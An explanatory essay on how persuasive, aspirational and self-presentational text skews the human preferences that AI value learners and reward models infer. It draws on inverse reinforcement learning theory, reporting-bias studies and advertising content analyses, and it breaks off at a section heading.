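# How marketing, publicity and self-presentation bias what AI systems learn about human preferences

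## What a value learner is and which desires it could learn

A value learner is an AI system that works out what people want from data about what they do, what they write and how they rate things. Researchers in AI safety took up the idea because nobody knows how to fully specify what people want. In *The value learning problem*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares (2015) warned that a very capable machine will do what its programmers programmed it to do, which may not match what they intended. A machine that learned what to value from examples might match their intentions better.

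A value learner's conclusions depend heavily on its examples. People publish much of what they say about human wants to sell something, win approval or present a life as enviable. A kitchen advertisement, for example, shows a family that longs to cook together every evening. A system that treats such material as a plain record of what families want may misjudge them, and may then rely on that misjudgment when it recommends products, gives advice or makes plans on someone's behalf.

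A value learner's preference model is the part that predicts what people want or would choose. It is sometimes a separate component that engineers can inspect and test, and sometimes only a pattern in how a language model completes sentences about people. Systems acquire a preference model in three main ways.

### Inference from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation, and the machine searches for behaviour that scores well. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes behaviour and searches for the reward function behind it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses the example of an expert who demonstrates routes through a city. An inverse method assigns weights to features of the routes, such as distance or traffic, then repeatedly checks the weights against the demonstrations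 and adjusts them to find those that best explain the expert's driving. With good weights, it can plan a trip the expert never made, whereas a program that merely copied the expert would learn only which turns to take on the streets it had seen.

All of this needs an assumption that links choosing to wanting. Economists call preferences inferred from choices "revealed preferences". Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the link that machine learning researchers use most, known as Boltzmann rationality. The probability that a person picks option $c$ grows exponentially with the utility $U$ that the person expects from it:

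$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses the best option. The person chooses at random when $\beta$ is zero and almost always takes the best option when $\beta$ is large. If two options differ by one unit of utility, the person picks the better one about 73% of the time when $\beta$ is 1 and about 95% of the time when $\beta$ is 3.

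So the formula tolerates mistakes only if they are random. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that real people err in consistent directions: they respond to how an option is framed, fear losses more than they value equal gains, and misjudge small probabilities. People also care about many outcomes that they never get a chance to act on, and *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) treats this as a basic limit on learning values from behavior alone.

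Words can fill some of that gap. A person can write precisely about a war, an inheritance or a death that no log of purchases would cover. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) points out more generally that a stated preference can in principle be as precise as its author likes, while a few past choices are usually consistent with several different preferences.

### Pretraining on text

Most language models first learn about human wants from text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, they learn to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large body of writing, much of it from the web. Learning values isn't part of the assigned task, but a model will better predict how a sentence about a tired nurse or a first-time car buyer continues if it has learned something about what nurses and car buyers want.

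*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) proposed building value learning on what text-trained networks already represent, instead of on inverse reinforcement learning, in the hope of reaching a much wider range of preferences than film choices or motor tasks reveal. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues further trained a pretrained language model on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments of everyday situations. The resulting model, Delphi, predicted how people would judge an act, for example that helping a friend is good but helping a friend spread fake news is bad. On situations it had not seen, its predictions matched the crowd's judgments 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a language model of the period without that extra training. Both systems are long out of date, but later models still combine the two sources they illustrate, general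 text and deliberate human judgments.

A register is a kind of text defined by its situation and purpose. Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, sort web documents into registers such as how-to instructions, narrative, opinion and "informational persuasion", which covers advertisements and commercial sites. A quality filter is a classifier that developers use to choose which documents to keep for pretraining. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) analyses the common version, in which developers train the classifier to tell a small reference collection from ordinary web text, score every web document with it, and keep only the top-scoring share. "Quality" therefore depends on the reference collection, which is Wikipedia for some developers and a set of questions and answers for others. The classifier does not directly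 measure whether a document is honest about people.

### Reward models and human ratings

After pretraining alone, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave one such model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation began with George W. Bush, then went on to state governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. A model with further training produced only the name and the dates of the two terms. This further training, which developers call post-training, shapes a model's behaviour with example instructions, ratings and rewards.

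Ratings enter through a recipe called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first teach the model to follow instructions. They then show raters pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer each rater prefers, and train a reward model, a network that gives any answer a single score. Finally they adjust the language model so that it produces answers with higher scores. The usual reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ depends only on the difference between their scores $r$:

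$$P(i > j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of two points gives the higher-scoring answer about an 88% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the scores so that the formula fits the recorded choices as closely as possible. As Lambert notes, the problem is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, since both involve inferring a hidden score from what people pick.

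The score reflects whatever standard the rater used, which is less obvious than the formula suggests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes this point in general terms. Lambert, for example, asks which of two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better, a question with no answer to look up. The rater may be a paid annotator, an expert, another AI system or an automatic check. A rater who likes glossy, confident prose will give it a higher score, regardless of what that rater wants in the rest of life. For the latest models, outsiders do not know how much of the rating humans do and how much AI systems do.

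Developers usually build reward models out of pretrained language models, so a picture of human wants that came from text can survive into the component that is supposed to represent human ratings. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) discusses two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the underlying pretrained models. They did not identify which texts were responsible, but their finding means that the contents of pretraining data matter even when developers later collect careful human ratings.

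### What a gym member wants

So far "what people want" has stood for one thing. A gym membership is enough to break it into three.

*Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) used attendance records to follow 7,752 members of three New England health clubs over three years. Members who signed up for a flat fee of more than $70 a month came 4.3 times a month on average. They paid over $17 a visit, when they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit.

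An actual desire is what a person wants as shown by choices made under ordinary conditions. Judging by attendance records, the average gym member of this kind wants about one visit a week. An endorsed ideal is what a person, on reflection, wishes to want or to be. The same member's ideal is probably to go more often, since many people feel that they exercise less than they should, as the economists Stehr and Sydnor observe. Quartz's *The surefire way to motivate yourself to go to the gym* describes a similar gap between forecasts and attendance, in a trial where 836 new gym members predicted three visits a week on average but were making one after eight weeks. A forecast is not quite an ideal, but people's ideals may well influence their forecasts.

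A depicted desire is what a text or image shows people as wanting, regardless of who made it or why. For example, the club might put up a poster of a lean runner on a treadmill at dawn, above a slogan about never settling. The poster depicts people as wanting to train hard, train early and look like the runner. Calling a desire "depicted" doesn't imply that the depiction is misleading, since novels, news reports and medical leaflets also depict desires, sometimes accurately.

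The poster may be wrong about people's ideal as well as about how often they go. A club that charges a flat fee earns the same from a member who stays at home, so the poster is meant to get people to enrol, and its designer will choose the ideal that does this best. A member who thought it over might want a back that doesn't hurt and an hour away from the phone, but if flat stomachs sell more memberships, the poster will show a flat stomach. It then matches neither the member's actual desire nor their endorsed ideal. The poster still carries some information, since one that appealed to nothing in anyone would sell nothing, but it reflects how strongly an image attracts people at the moment of purchase.

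Choices, such as signing a contract, can also mislead a learner. A learner that saw only gym contracts and assumed that signers forecast their attendance accurately would conclude that monthly members go at least twice a week. DellaVigna and Malmendier warn against this inference. The members they studied let an average of 2.31 full months pass between their last visit and cancellation, at a cost of $187, so a learner would also be wrong to count each paid month as a sign of wanting the gym. The economists think the most likely cause is overconfidence about future self-control or efficiency, but they allow that pressure from the clubs' sales staff could explain most of what they found. In that case, selling had already shaped some of the choices. This is why the definition of actual desire requires ordinary conditions, and why attendance is better evidence of it than enrolment.

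Researchers disagree over which desires a machine should learn, but none of the three works discussed here proposes the desires in the poster. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues for people's aspirations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace preferences with standards that the affected parties negotiate. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) finds it unclear which layer of a person's preferences has authority.

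### Who writes, for whom and why

Three kinds of material are especially likely to depict desires that people neither act on nor endorse. Persuasive text is written mainly to change what the reader buys, believes or does. Aspirational media are texts or images that show a life the audience is meant to wish for. Self-presentation is what people or organisations publish about themselves. The three kinds differ in who makes them and what the maker stands to gain.

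| Kind | Who makes it | For whom | What the maker gains | At the gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive text | Sellers, publicists, campaigners | People who might buy, agree or act | A sale, a vote, good coverage | The membership advertisement; a press release about a new branch |
| Aspirational media | Magazines, film-makers, lifestyle brands | An audience that enjoys looking at a life it lacks | Attention, and the income that attention brings | A glossy feature on an athlete's mornings |
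| Self-presentation | The person or organisation on show | Friends, employers, customers, strangers | Approval, status, trust | A member's photograph after a workout; the club's "about us" page |

These categories overlap. If the club pays a popular member to post that photograph, the post is both self-presentation and advertising, and for most viewers it is also aspirational. The incentive is still worth tracking because it affects which way the material is likely to be biased. Someone selling memberships has reason to exaggerate how much people want to work out. Someone posting about a workout has reason to seem like a person who works out, which is a claim about character, and will tend to choose whatever the intended audience admires. Neither has to lie. The photograph may accurately show the one morning that month when the member went to the club, but there are no photographs of the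 mornings the member skipped.

The remaining questions are how far material of this sort biases the preference models that AI systems learn, and what reduces the bias. The first is hard to answer because an advertisement can misrepresent people badly but have no effect on a model whose developers filtered it out of the training data. A model can also learn an idealised picture of people from another source, such as raters who preferred flattering answers. Showing that advertisements biased a model therefore requires evidence from the training data that links the two.

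## Why persuasive text misleads a learner that reads it as description

A learner that reads text, like one that watches choices, needs an assumption that links its data to what people want. Its source model is what it assumes about why someone wrote a text and how the content depends on the truth. The simplest source model is that people write what they want, so a preference appears in text about as often as people hold it. Developers rarely choose this model on purpose, but a system implicitly uses it when it counts how often each preference appears in text and reports the counts as facts about people.

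When a writer is trying to sell something, the text depends on what sells, and only indirectly on what people want. A learner that reads the text as description still infers the preferences that would have produced it if everyone had written candidly. It will usually find some that fit, because some imaginable population could have written almost any text candidly.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put this in a general form. Write $R^*$ for what people really want, $g$ for the process that really turns wants into data, and $f$ for the process the learner assumes. Given unlimited data, the learner settles on some answer $R_H$ for which

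$$f(R_H) = g(R^*)$$

The learner infers whichever wants would have produced the observed data if its assumption were true. When $f$ differs from $g$, that inference can be wrong, and collecting more data doesn't help, because it only determines $g(R^*)$ more precisely. Skalse and Abate mainly had behaviour in mind, but their definition lets $f$ and $g$ produce any kind of data, including text.

### One car buyer in five

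The following example uses invented numbers. One car buyer in five wants a car chiefly for adventure. The other four care most about something else, such as getting to work or keeping costs down. A learner reads a large collection of texts about cars, each of which gives one main reason for wanting one. Advertisements make up 60% of the collection, and 70% of them show adventure. The other 40% are honest reviews, whose writers mention adventure exactly as often as buyers want it, which is 20% of the time. A learner that reads everything as description estimates the share of adventure-seekers as

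$$0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.50$$

The true share is 0.20. With 100 texts, the learner's estimate would usually fall between 0.40 and 0.60. With a million texts, it would usually fall between 0.499 and 0.501. The additional texts shrink the margin of error, but the estimate is still about 0.30 too high, and the margin of error does not reflect that bias.

The error equals the share of advertisements in the text times the gap between what they show and the truth, here 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If advertisements made up only a tenth of the text, the error would be 0.05 and the estimate 0.25. In real data, the share of marketing and the gap between advertisements and the values people hold can only be found by measurement.

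A language model doesn't have to average in this way. To predict the next word well, it has to learn that adventure is common in advertisements and less common in reviews, so it can keep the two rates separate. But when someone asks it what car buyers want, its answer may depend on which kind of text the question resembles, and skill at predicting text doesn't by itself make it favour the reviews. The figure of 0.50 is best read as the result when nothing in the training or the question separates the two kinds of text.

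### Selection, exaggeration and omission

The 70% in the example arises because advertisers choose which wants to show. Each advertisement can be accurate, like the gym member's photograph, because some buyers do want adventure. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, in *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, give the example of an investigator with drug-company funding who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. Checking each statement against the facts would not catch the error, which is in the proportions.

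Exaggeration in advertising makes people's wants look stronger than they are. A real adventure-seeker might enjoy a dirt track twice a year, while the advertisement shows someone who lives for it. This doesn't affect a learner that only counts themes, but one that estimates how much people would give up for adventure will overestimate it, as well as misjudging how many people want adventure. The two errors need separate fixes, because developers could rebalance the advertisements until exactly 20% showed adventure, and the people in them would still seem to want it more than real adventure-seekers do.

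Omission is the absence of wants that hardly anyone writes about. Car buyers want a heater that works and doors that shut, and may well care about these more than about adventure. But nearly every new car has them, so an advertiser gains little by mentioning them. Reviewers tend to skip them too, since readers take them for granted. Omission is therefore harder to correct than selection, because removing the advertisements doesn't restore the missing wants. The example's assumption that reviews are perfectly representative is also generous for this reason.

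In language research, reporting bias is the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) demonstrated it in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* with counts of phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006.

| Phrase | Count | Phrase | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| "murdered" | 2,843,529 | "breathed" | 725,034 |
| "was late" | 368,922 | "was on time" | 23,997 |
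| "won the race" | 66,011 | "lost the race" | 10,430 |
| plane crash or accident | 603,933 | motorcycle crash or accident | 269,158 |

A learner that treated these counts as real frequencies would estimate that people are late fifteen times as often as they are on time. It would also rank plane crashes as more common than motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006.

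Gordon and Van Durme attribute the bias to speakers leaving out what listeners already know, a principle that the philosopher Paul Grice described, and favouring what listeners will find interesting. People are also more likely to mention something they value, even when it is unsurprising. A learner of values therefore can't tell from frequency alone whether people rarely mention a want because it is unimportant or because it is too obvious to state.

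It is less clear how far language models inherit the bias. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that writers name an object's colour less often when the object has only one typical colour, and proposed that models pick up the distortion. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested larger models, such as GPT-3 and PaLM, on the typical colours of things. They did significantly better than smaller models and matched human judgments more closely, so greater size had overcome at least this kind of omission.

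*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) studied models that learn from images and their captions. People who write captions seldom mention where objects are relative to each other, what is absent, or what happened before or after. Across 32 versions of an open model, more data and more parameters did not improve performance on questions about position or time, and improved it only very slightly on negation. Asking people for the missing information worked much better. Under one widely used dataset's instructions, 2 captions in 100 contained a negation and 2 in 100 mentioned what happened before or after. When the instructions asked for these details, the numbers rose to 52 and 44.

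Neither result is about what people want, and ordinary wants probably fall somewhere between the two cases. Few people praise a working heater, but many complain about a broken one, and a capable model can infer from the complaints that people want heaters that work. Gordon and Van Durme suggest something similar for facts. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, though hardly anyone states that directly. They doubt that any single remedy is enough.

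### Undoing the distortion

A learner that knows it is reading advertisements can try to reverse the slant. Suppose advertisers pay some attention to market research, so that the share of advertisements showing adventure rises with the true share of adventure-seekers, $t$:

$$\text{depicted share} = 0.6 + 0.5\,t$$

The rule can hold only while $t$ is at most 0.8, since no share can exceed one. When $t$ is 0.20, the rule gives 0.70, as in the example. A learner given the rule can subtract 0.6 from 0.70 and divide by 0.5 to recover 0.20. The advertisements are then good evidence of $t$, even though they are as slanted as before.

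Research on learning from behaviour supports the same conclusion. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) compared learners that knew which kind of irrationality a person had with learners that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption harmed learning far more than differences between the kinds of irrationality did. By analogy, a slant in a text may be less of a problem when the learner knows about it than when the learner is mistaken about it.

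The learner can easily be wrong about the source model, though. If it takes the constant to be 0.55 instead of 0.6, it computes (0.70 − 0.55) / 0.5 = 0.30, when the true answer is 0.20. The error of 0.05 in the constant becomes an error of 0.10 in the answer because the calculation divides it by the slope of 0.5, which measures how closely advertisers follow what people want. If the slope were 0.1, and the constant 0.68 so that the advertisements still came out at 70%, underestimating the constant by 0.05 would give an answer of 0.70 instead of 0.20.

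The method fails when the slope is zero. If every agency copies the same successful formula, for example, 70% of advertisements might show adventure whatever buyers want. Those advertisements would be equally likely under every possible truth about buyers' preferences, so a careful learner should finish with the same beliefs it started with.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, name these two kinds of failure. With the flat slope, the reward is only "partially identifiable", because several sets of wants would produce the same data and even a perfect source model can't determine which set is correct. The misjudged constant is an example of misspecification, in which the learner's model of how the data arose is wrong.

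### A model of speakers with motives

A learner might get figures like 0.6 and 0.5 by reasoning about what the speaker stands to gain. In *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, Oktar and colleagues (2025) worked out how an ideal listener should treat a recommendation from someone who may profit from it.

Their model begins with the speaker's motives. If the listener takes action $a$, the listener receives a reward $R_L(a)$ and the speaker receives $R_S(a)$. The speaker cares about a mixture of the two:

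$$R_{\text{Joint}}(a) = \lambda R_L(a) + (1 - \lambda) R_S(a)$$

The number $\lambda$ is the speaker's benevolence. At zero the speaker is purely selfish, and at one purely altruistic.

To decide what to say, the speaker imagines a naive listener who takes advice at face value, and who takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid u)$ after hearing the utterance $u$. The speaker then chooses an utterance by a version of the Boltzmann formula:

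$$P_S(u) \propto \exp\left(\beta \sum_{a} R_{\text{Joint}}(a)\, \pi(a \mid u)\right)$$

Here $\beta$ measures how reliably the speaker picks the utterance that serves the mixed reward best. The real listener is "vigilant" and works backwards with Bayes' rule, asking how likely the speaker would have been to say this under each possible state of affairs:

$$P_L(R_L \mid u) \propto P(R_L) \sum_{R_S,\,\lambda} P_S(u \mid R_S, R_L, \lambda)\, P(R_S)\, P(\lambda)$$

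The sum runs over the speaker's possible incentives and levels of benevolence, each weighted by how plausible the listener finds it. If the listener knows both, only one term remains.

In another invented example, an acquaintance recommends one of two cars. The better car is worth 1 to the listener and the worse one 0, the listener starts with even odds, a naive listener would always follow the advice, and $\beta$ is 3. If the acquaintance weighs both parties equally ($\lambda$ = 0.5) and earns nothing, the listener should become about 82% confident that the recommended car is better. If the acquaintance earns a commission worth 1 for recommending that car, this falls to about 66%, because the commission partly explains the recommendation. The listener stays at 50% if the acquaintance is purely selfish and on commission, and reaches 95% if the acquaintance is purely altruistic, with or without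 a commission.

People reason in much this way. In the first experiment by Oktar and colleagues, 626 adults judged recommendations about credit cards, houses and medicines, and their average judgments correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 or higher in all three domains. Larger incentives raised trust when speaker and listener shared the payoff, as the model predicts. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same model to evaluate language models.

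The model needs some adaptation to apply to value learning, because its listener wants to know which car to buy, whereas a value learner is a bystander who wants to know what buyers in general care about. A seller's reward also depends on what buyers care about, which is why advertisements have a slope above zero. Even a purely selfish advertiser can therefore leave usable evidence about wants, provided the learner knows how wants translate into sales. The naive listener is also a simplification, since real advertisers know that audiences discount what they hear.

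A bigger obstacle is that the author of a web page seldom announces an incentive. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) deals with unknown motives by having the listener infer the state of the world $w$ and the speaker's bias $b$ together:

$$P(w, b \mid u) \propto P_S(u \mid w, b)\, P(w)$$

A page that mentions adventure in every line would be evidence both that the public likes adventure and that the writer sells off-road cars. How much weight the learner gives each explanation depends on the probability it assigned to each beforehand.

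### Limits on any correction

Without prior beliefs, a learner may be unable to work out both the wants and the source model, however much data it has. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that it can't do so for behaviour. They assume the learner knows what a person would do in every situation and must split this behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", the rule that turns rewards into actions and contains all the person's irrationality. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because the learner can choose the planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour.

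The natural reply is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes an explanation, and find that some useless explanations are about as simple as any can be:

- The person wants nothing and would act this way regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds.
- The person wants the opposite, and always fails.

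Each of the useless explanations needs little beyond a description of the behaviour itself. Simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible explanation from its mirror image, in which both the wants and the planner are reversed. These proofs assume a programming language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. The further claim that a sensible explanation is longer than the useless ones is a conjecture, supported by informal arguments about how complicated human irrationality is.

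The one-line proof also applies to text, since it never uses the fact that behaviour consists of actions. For any collection of text and any set of wants, some source model connects them. Advertisements that show adventure 70% of the time fit a public in which 20% want it and advertisers follow the rule above just as well as they fit one in which 70% want it and advertisers are candid. The simplicity result probably applies too. "People write what they want" is the textual counterpart of the person who always succeeds, so a learner that favours simple explanations may drift towards this naive reading.

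Text has one advantage over bare behaviour, because people also write about advertising, salesmen's motives and purchases they regret. A learner could use this to work out which texts to distrust, but only if it assumes that the people complaining are more candid than the people selling. Armstrong and Mindermann call such starting points normative assumptions. They think people must share some, since people often agree about one another's motives, and they hope that a few modest ones would be enough for a machine. One candidate would be that purchases under ordinary conditions are at least rough evidence of what people want.

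No source model will be exactly right, so it matters a lot whether a nearly right one is good enough. Theorists disagree about whether it is.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that no model in which behaviour changes continuously with rewards, including Boltzmann rationality, can guarantee that a small error about behaviour leads to a small error about wants. They count two reward functions as close if both rank the possible ways of behaving similarly. For example, someone with a faint preference for tea behaves almost exactly like someone with a faint preference for coffee, so a tiny error about behaviour can reverse the inferred preference. In standard models, even slightly misjudging how steeply a person discounts the future also removes any useful guarantee, but misjudging $\beta$ does not harm the inferred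 ranking. These results concern the worst case, and getting a faint preference backwards may matter very little to the person.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that when actions can vary continuously, they can always construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes and yet leads it to a very large error. The construction alters the person's behaviour at precisely the actions the learner happens to observe, which they consider unlikely to occur naturally.

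Their main theorem is more hopeful. Let $\theta^*$ be the numbers that describe the true reward and $\tilde\theta$ the learner's estimate of them. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

where $D$ is the average divergence between the person's real behaviour and the behaviour the learner assumes. A better model of people thus guarantees a tighter limit on the error. The theorem requires that a single reward fits the data best. It also requires "strong log-concavity", which roughly means that as the reward for an option rises, the person never goes from liking it more to liking it less. The constant $c$ measures how sharply the fit worsens as the estimate moves away from the best one. In simple grid worlds and a moon-landing game, with simulated biases and with a model trained on ten human players, the error did shrink as the assumed behaviour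 approached the real behaviour.

Skalse and Abate object that most real data fit many rewards equally well, and that two rewards with nearly the same numbers can rank everything in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails. These objections are fair, but the conditions of the encouraging theorem could still hold, and the experiments by Hong and colleagues suggest that they sometimes do.

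These results apply to text to different degrees. The theorems about discounting assume a person who moves through a finite set of situations, with a discount rate and known odds for the consequences of each action, and a collection of advertisements has no obvious equivalent. The argument about near-indifference requires far weaker assumptions. If the public were split almost evenly between adventure and comfort, advertisers would probably produce almost the same advertisements whichever side was slightly larger.

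A lemma in Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper applies directly to text. If a learner's model of behaviour is wrong in a way that can mislead it about what people want, it can also be misled by anything computed from that behaviour, even if it understands the computation perfectly. For example, a market report that summarises car sales is no safer to learn from than the sales themselves.

The hopeful theorem transfers most easily, if writing a text counts as the action. The car example meets the theorem's conditions as long as the slope is above zero, because there is only one number to estimate and one value fits best. But $c$ shrinks roughly with the square of the slope, so halving the slope makes the limit on the squared error about four times as large. Calculating that limit requires knowing the slope, which can only be estimated by comparing what advertisements show with what people say or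 do elsewhere.

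## Content analyses comparing values in advertisements with values people hold

Long before language models existed, marketing researchers were counting the values in advertisements and sometimes comparing the counts with surveys, mostly because of a debate over whether advertising reflects society or distorts it.

### How researchers count values

In a content analysis, researchers sort texts or images into categories and count how often each category occurs. Ahuvia (2001) gives the example of asking whether women make up a larger share of the spokespeople in American magazine advertisements than they did in 1950. Researchers would draw a representative sample of advertisements, code each one and compare the counts across years.

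Values are harder to code than a spokesperson's sex. O'Driscoll (2021), in *Documenting the changing cultural values in TV advertising in Ireland*, describes a 1970s washing-up liquid advertisement, set aboard a fast train, that likens the product's efficiency to the railway's. One coder might reasonably code it as modernity and another as effectiveness.

Researchers try to settle such cases with the written definitions in a coding scheme. Richard Pollay, a marketing scholar, published the best-known scheme in 1983. It had more than 40 categories, and later researchers shortened and adapted it. O'Driscoll used 19 categories. "Success/status", for example, covers advertisements in which the product raises the user's standing with others, gives the user a feeling of control or helps the user reach a life goal.

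The studies also count values differently. O'Driscoll gave each of 214 Irish advertisements one dominant value, and gave 120 of them a secondary value. In *Reklamlarda Değerler* ("Values in Advertisements"), Onay marked each of 25 values as present or absent in 400 Turkish television advertisements from 2007, so one advertisement could count towards several values. Family appears in 10.5% of the Turkish advertisements and is the dominant value in 4.7% of the Irish ones. The Irish figure rises to 8.9% when secondary values are included, so most of the gap comes from the counting rule.

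Researchers usually have two or more people code the same material and check how well they agree. Onay and a second coder tried the scheme on a tenth of the sample and reached a reliability of 0.86. What such a number means depends on whether it allows for luck. Suppose two coders each tick a rare value for 10% of advertisements, entirely at random. They will still agree on 82% of the advertisements, nearly always because both left the box empty. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

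$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the agreement the coders reached and $p_e$ is the agreement they would reach by chance. If they agreed on 86% of advertisements, kappa would be 0.22 for the rare value but 0.72 for a value that each coder ticked half the time. A single reliability figure for a whole scheme is therefore a poor guide to the reliability of its rare categories, such as respect, which Onay found in 6 of 400 advertisements.

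O'Driscoll coded alone, so the Irish counts have no figure for agreement between coders. She chose this approach, known as interpretive content analysis, because it lets a coder who knows the material well take context into account. However, another researcher might not get the same counts.

For the other half of the comparison, researchers ask people to rate or rank values and then average the answers. One common questionnaire, the List of Values, has nine items. The relative importance of each value in a population is its value profile, and the relative frequency of each value in a set of advertisements is the profile of the advertisements. To compare the two, someone has to decide which category corresponds to which survey item. Here is a rough attempt for the List of Values and the Irish scheme:

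| Survey item | Closest category in the Irish scheme | Share of Irish advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Fun and enjoyment in life | Enjoyment/leisure | 18.2% |
| Being well respected; a sense of accomplishment | Success/status | 13.6% |
| Excitement | Adventure | 5.6% |
| Warm relationships with others | Family | 4.7% |
| A sense of belonging | Group belongingness | 3.3% |
| Security; self-respect; self-fulfilment | None | – |
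| None | Quality, convenience or economy | 18.2% |

The University of Oregon's *Americans want self-respect, more than ever* (2010) reports that Americans' desire for self-respect grew across surveys from 1976, 1986 and 2007, while their need for security and belonging declined. The Irish scheme has no category for self-respect, so it could not measure how often advertisements appeal to it. Conversely, nearly a fifth of the Irish advertisements mainly promise that the product works, is handy or is cheap, and the survey list has no corresponding item.

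Once the categories match, a correlation across values measures how similar the profiles are. It is close to 1 if the values that appear most in advertisements are also the ones people rate highest, and close to 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

### The distorted mirror

In *The Distorted Mirror* (1986), Pollay reviewed what North American scholars in the humanities and social sciences had written about advertising's effects on culture. He argued that advertisers choose the values they believe will sell best from those a society already has, as in the earlier example of car advertisements.

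Morris Holbrook, another marketing scholar, took the opposite side in 1987, arguing that a society's circumstances shape its values and that advertising reflects those values without having much effect on them. Advertising researchers have called this the "mirror" position ever since, and they call the opposing view, that advertising shapes its audience's values, the "mold" position.

Pollay replied the same year. As Onay summarises the reply, advertising cannot be an accurate mirror because some values are more commercially useful than others. They may be easier to attach to the products on sale, easier to picture or dramatise, or more likely to get a strong response from consumers. Success, for instance, is easy to associate with a watch or a car, but it is hard to think of a product that suits humility. Pollay added that people who work in advertising have their own professional subculture,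 so the values in their work may differ from those of wider society.

The first three reasons mostly make some values permanently more visible than others, which corresponds to the constant in a learner's rule for reading advertisements. A professional subculture could also reduce the slope, because agencies that follow their own taste respond less to changes in what the public wants.

Pollay and Gallagher measured the value profile of advertising in *Advertising and cultural values* (1990) and found it highly consistent over time and across media. It correlated weakly with the values of the population at large and of heavy media users. They concluded that this seriously challenges the conventional idea that advertising merely mirrors society. In the earlier *Keeping Advertising from Going Down in History — Unfairly* (1988), Pollay presented American data from print advertisements of 1900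 to 1980 and television advertisements of the 1970s, and described the ranking of values more cautiously as showing "some stability".

The two findings are more informative together than apart. Measurement error always weakens a correlation, roughly according to

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\rho_a\, \rho_s}$$

where $\rho_a$ and $\rho_s$ are the reliabilities of the advertising profile and the survey profile. If coders had applied the categories haphazardly, the advertising profile would probably have jumped around from decade to decade, and it didn't. With reliabilities of, say, 0.9 and 0.8, a perfect match would still show up as a correlation of 0.85. So random error is an unlikely explanation for a low correlation. A poor match between the categories and the survey items remains a possible one, since the same mismatch would recur in every decade and every medium.

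The result for heavy media users also bears on the mold position. If advertising strongly shaped its audience's values, the values of the people who saw the most of it should have come to resemble those in advertisements. Heavy users' values were also far from the advertising profile, which suggests that any such influence was limited or slow, or affected everyone about equally. This evidence is indirect, since heavy users may differ from other people in many ways. Pollay and Gallagher believed that advertising influences attitudes and preferences, but according to O'Driscoll they thought it very hard to show that advertising makes the values it contains more important in society.

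*Think of me as evil* (2021), a campaign report from the Common Cause Foundation, calls it contrived to distinguish between advertising that mirrors people's values and advertising that manipulates them. It argues that advertisers have to stay near existing tastes to be effective, quoting the historian Stephen Fox's remark that consumers "must be nudged but still balk at being shoved", but that advertisements may still reinforce the values they pick. That seems right, but an AI system learning from advertisements mostly needs to know how closely the desires they depict match people's desires at a given time. Whether the advertisements helped to produce those desires matters less for accuracy, though it may matter a great deal for which desires the system ought to serve.

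### Which values and which people advertisements favour

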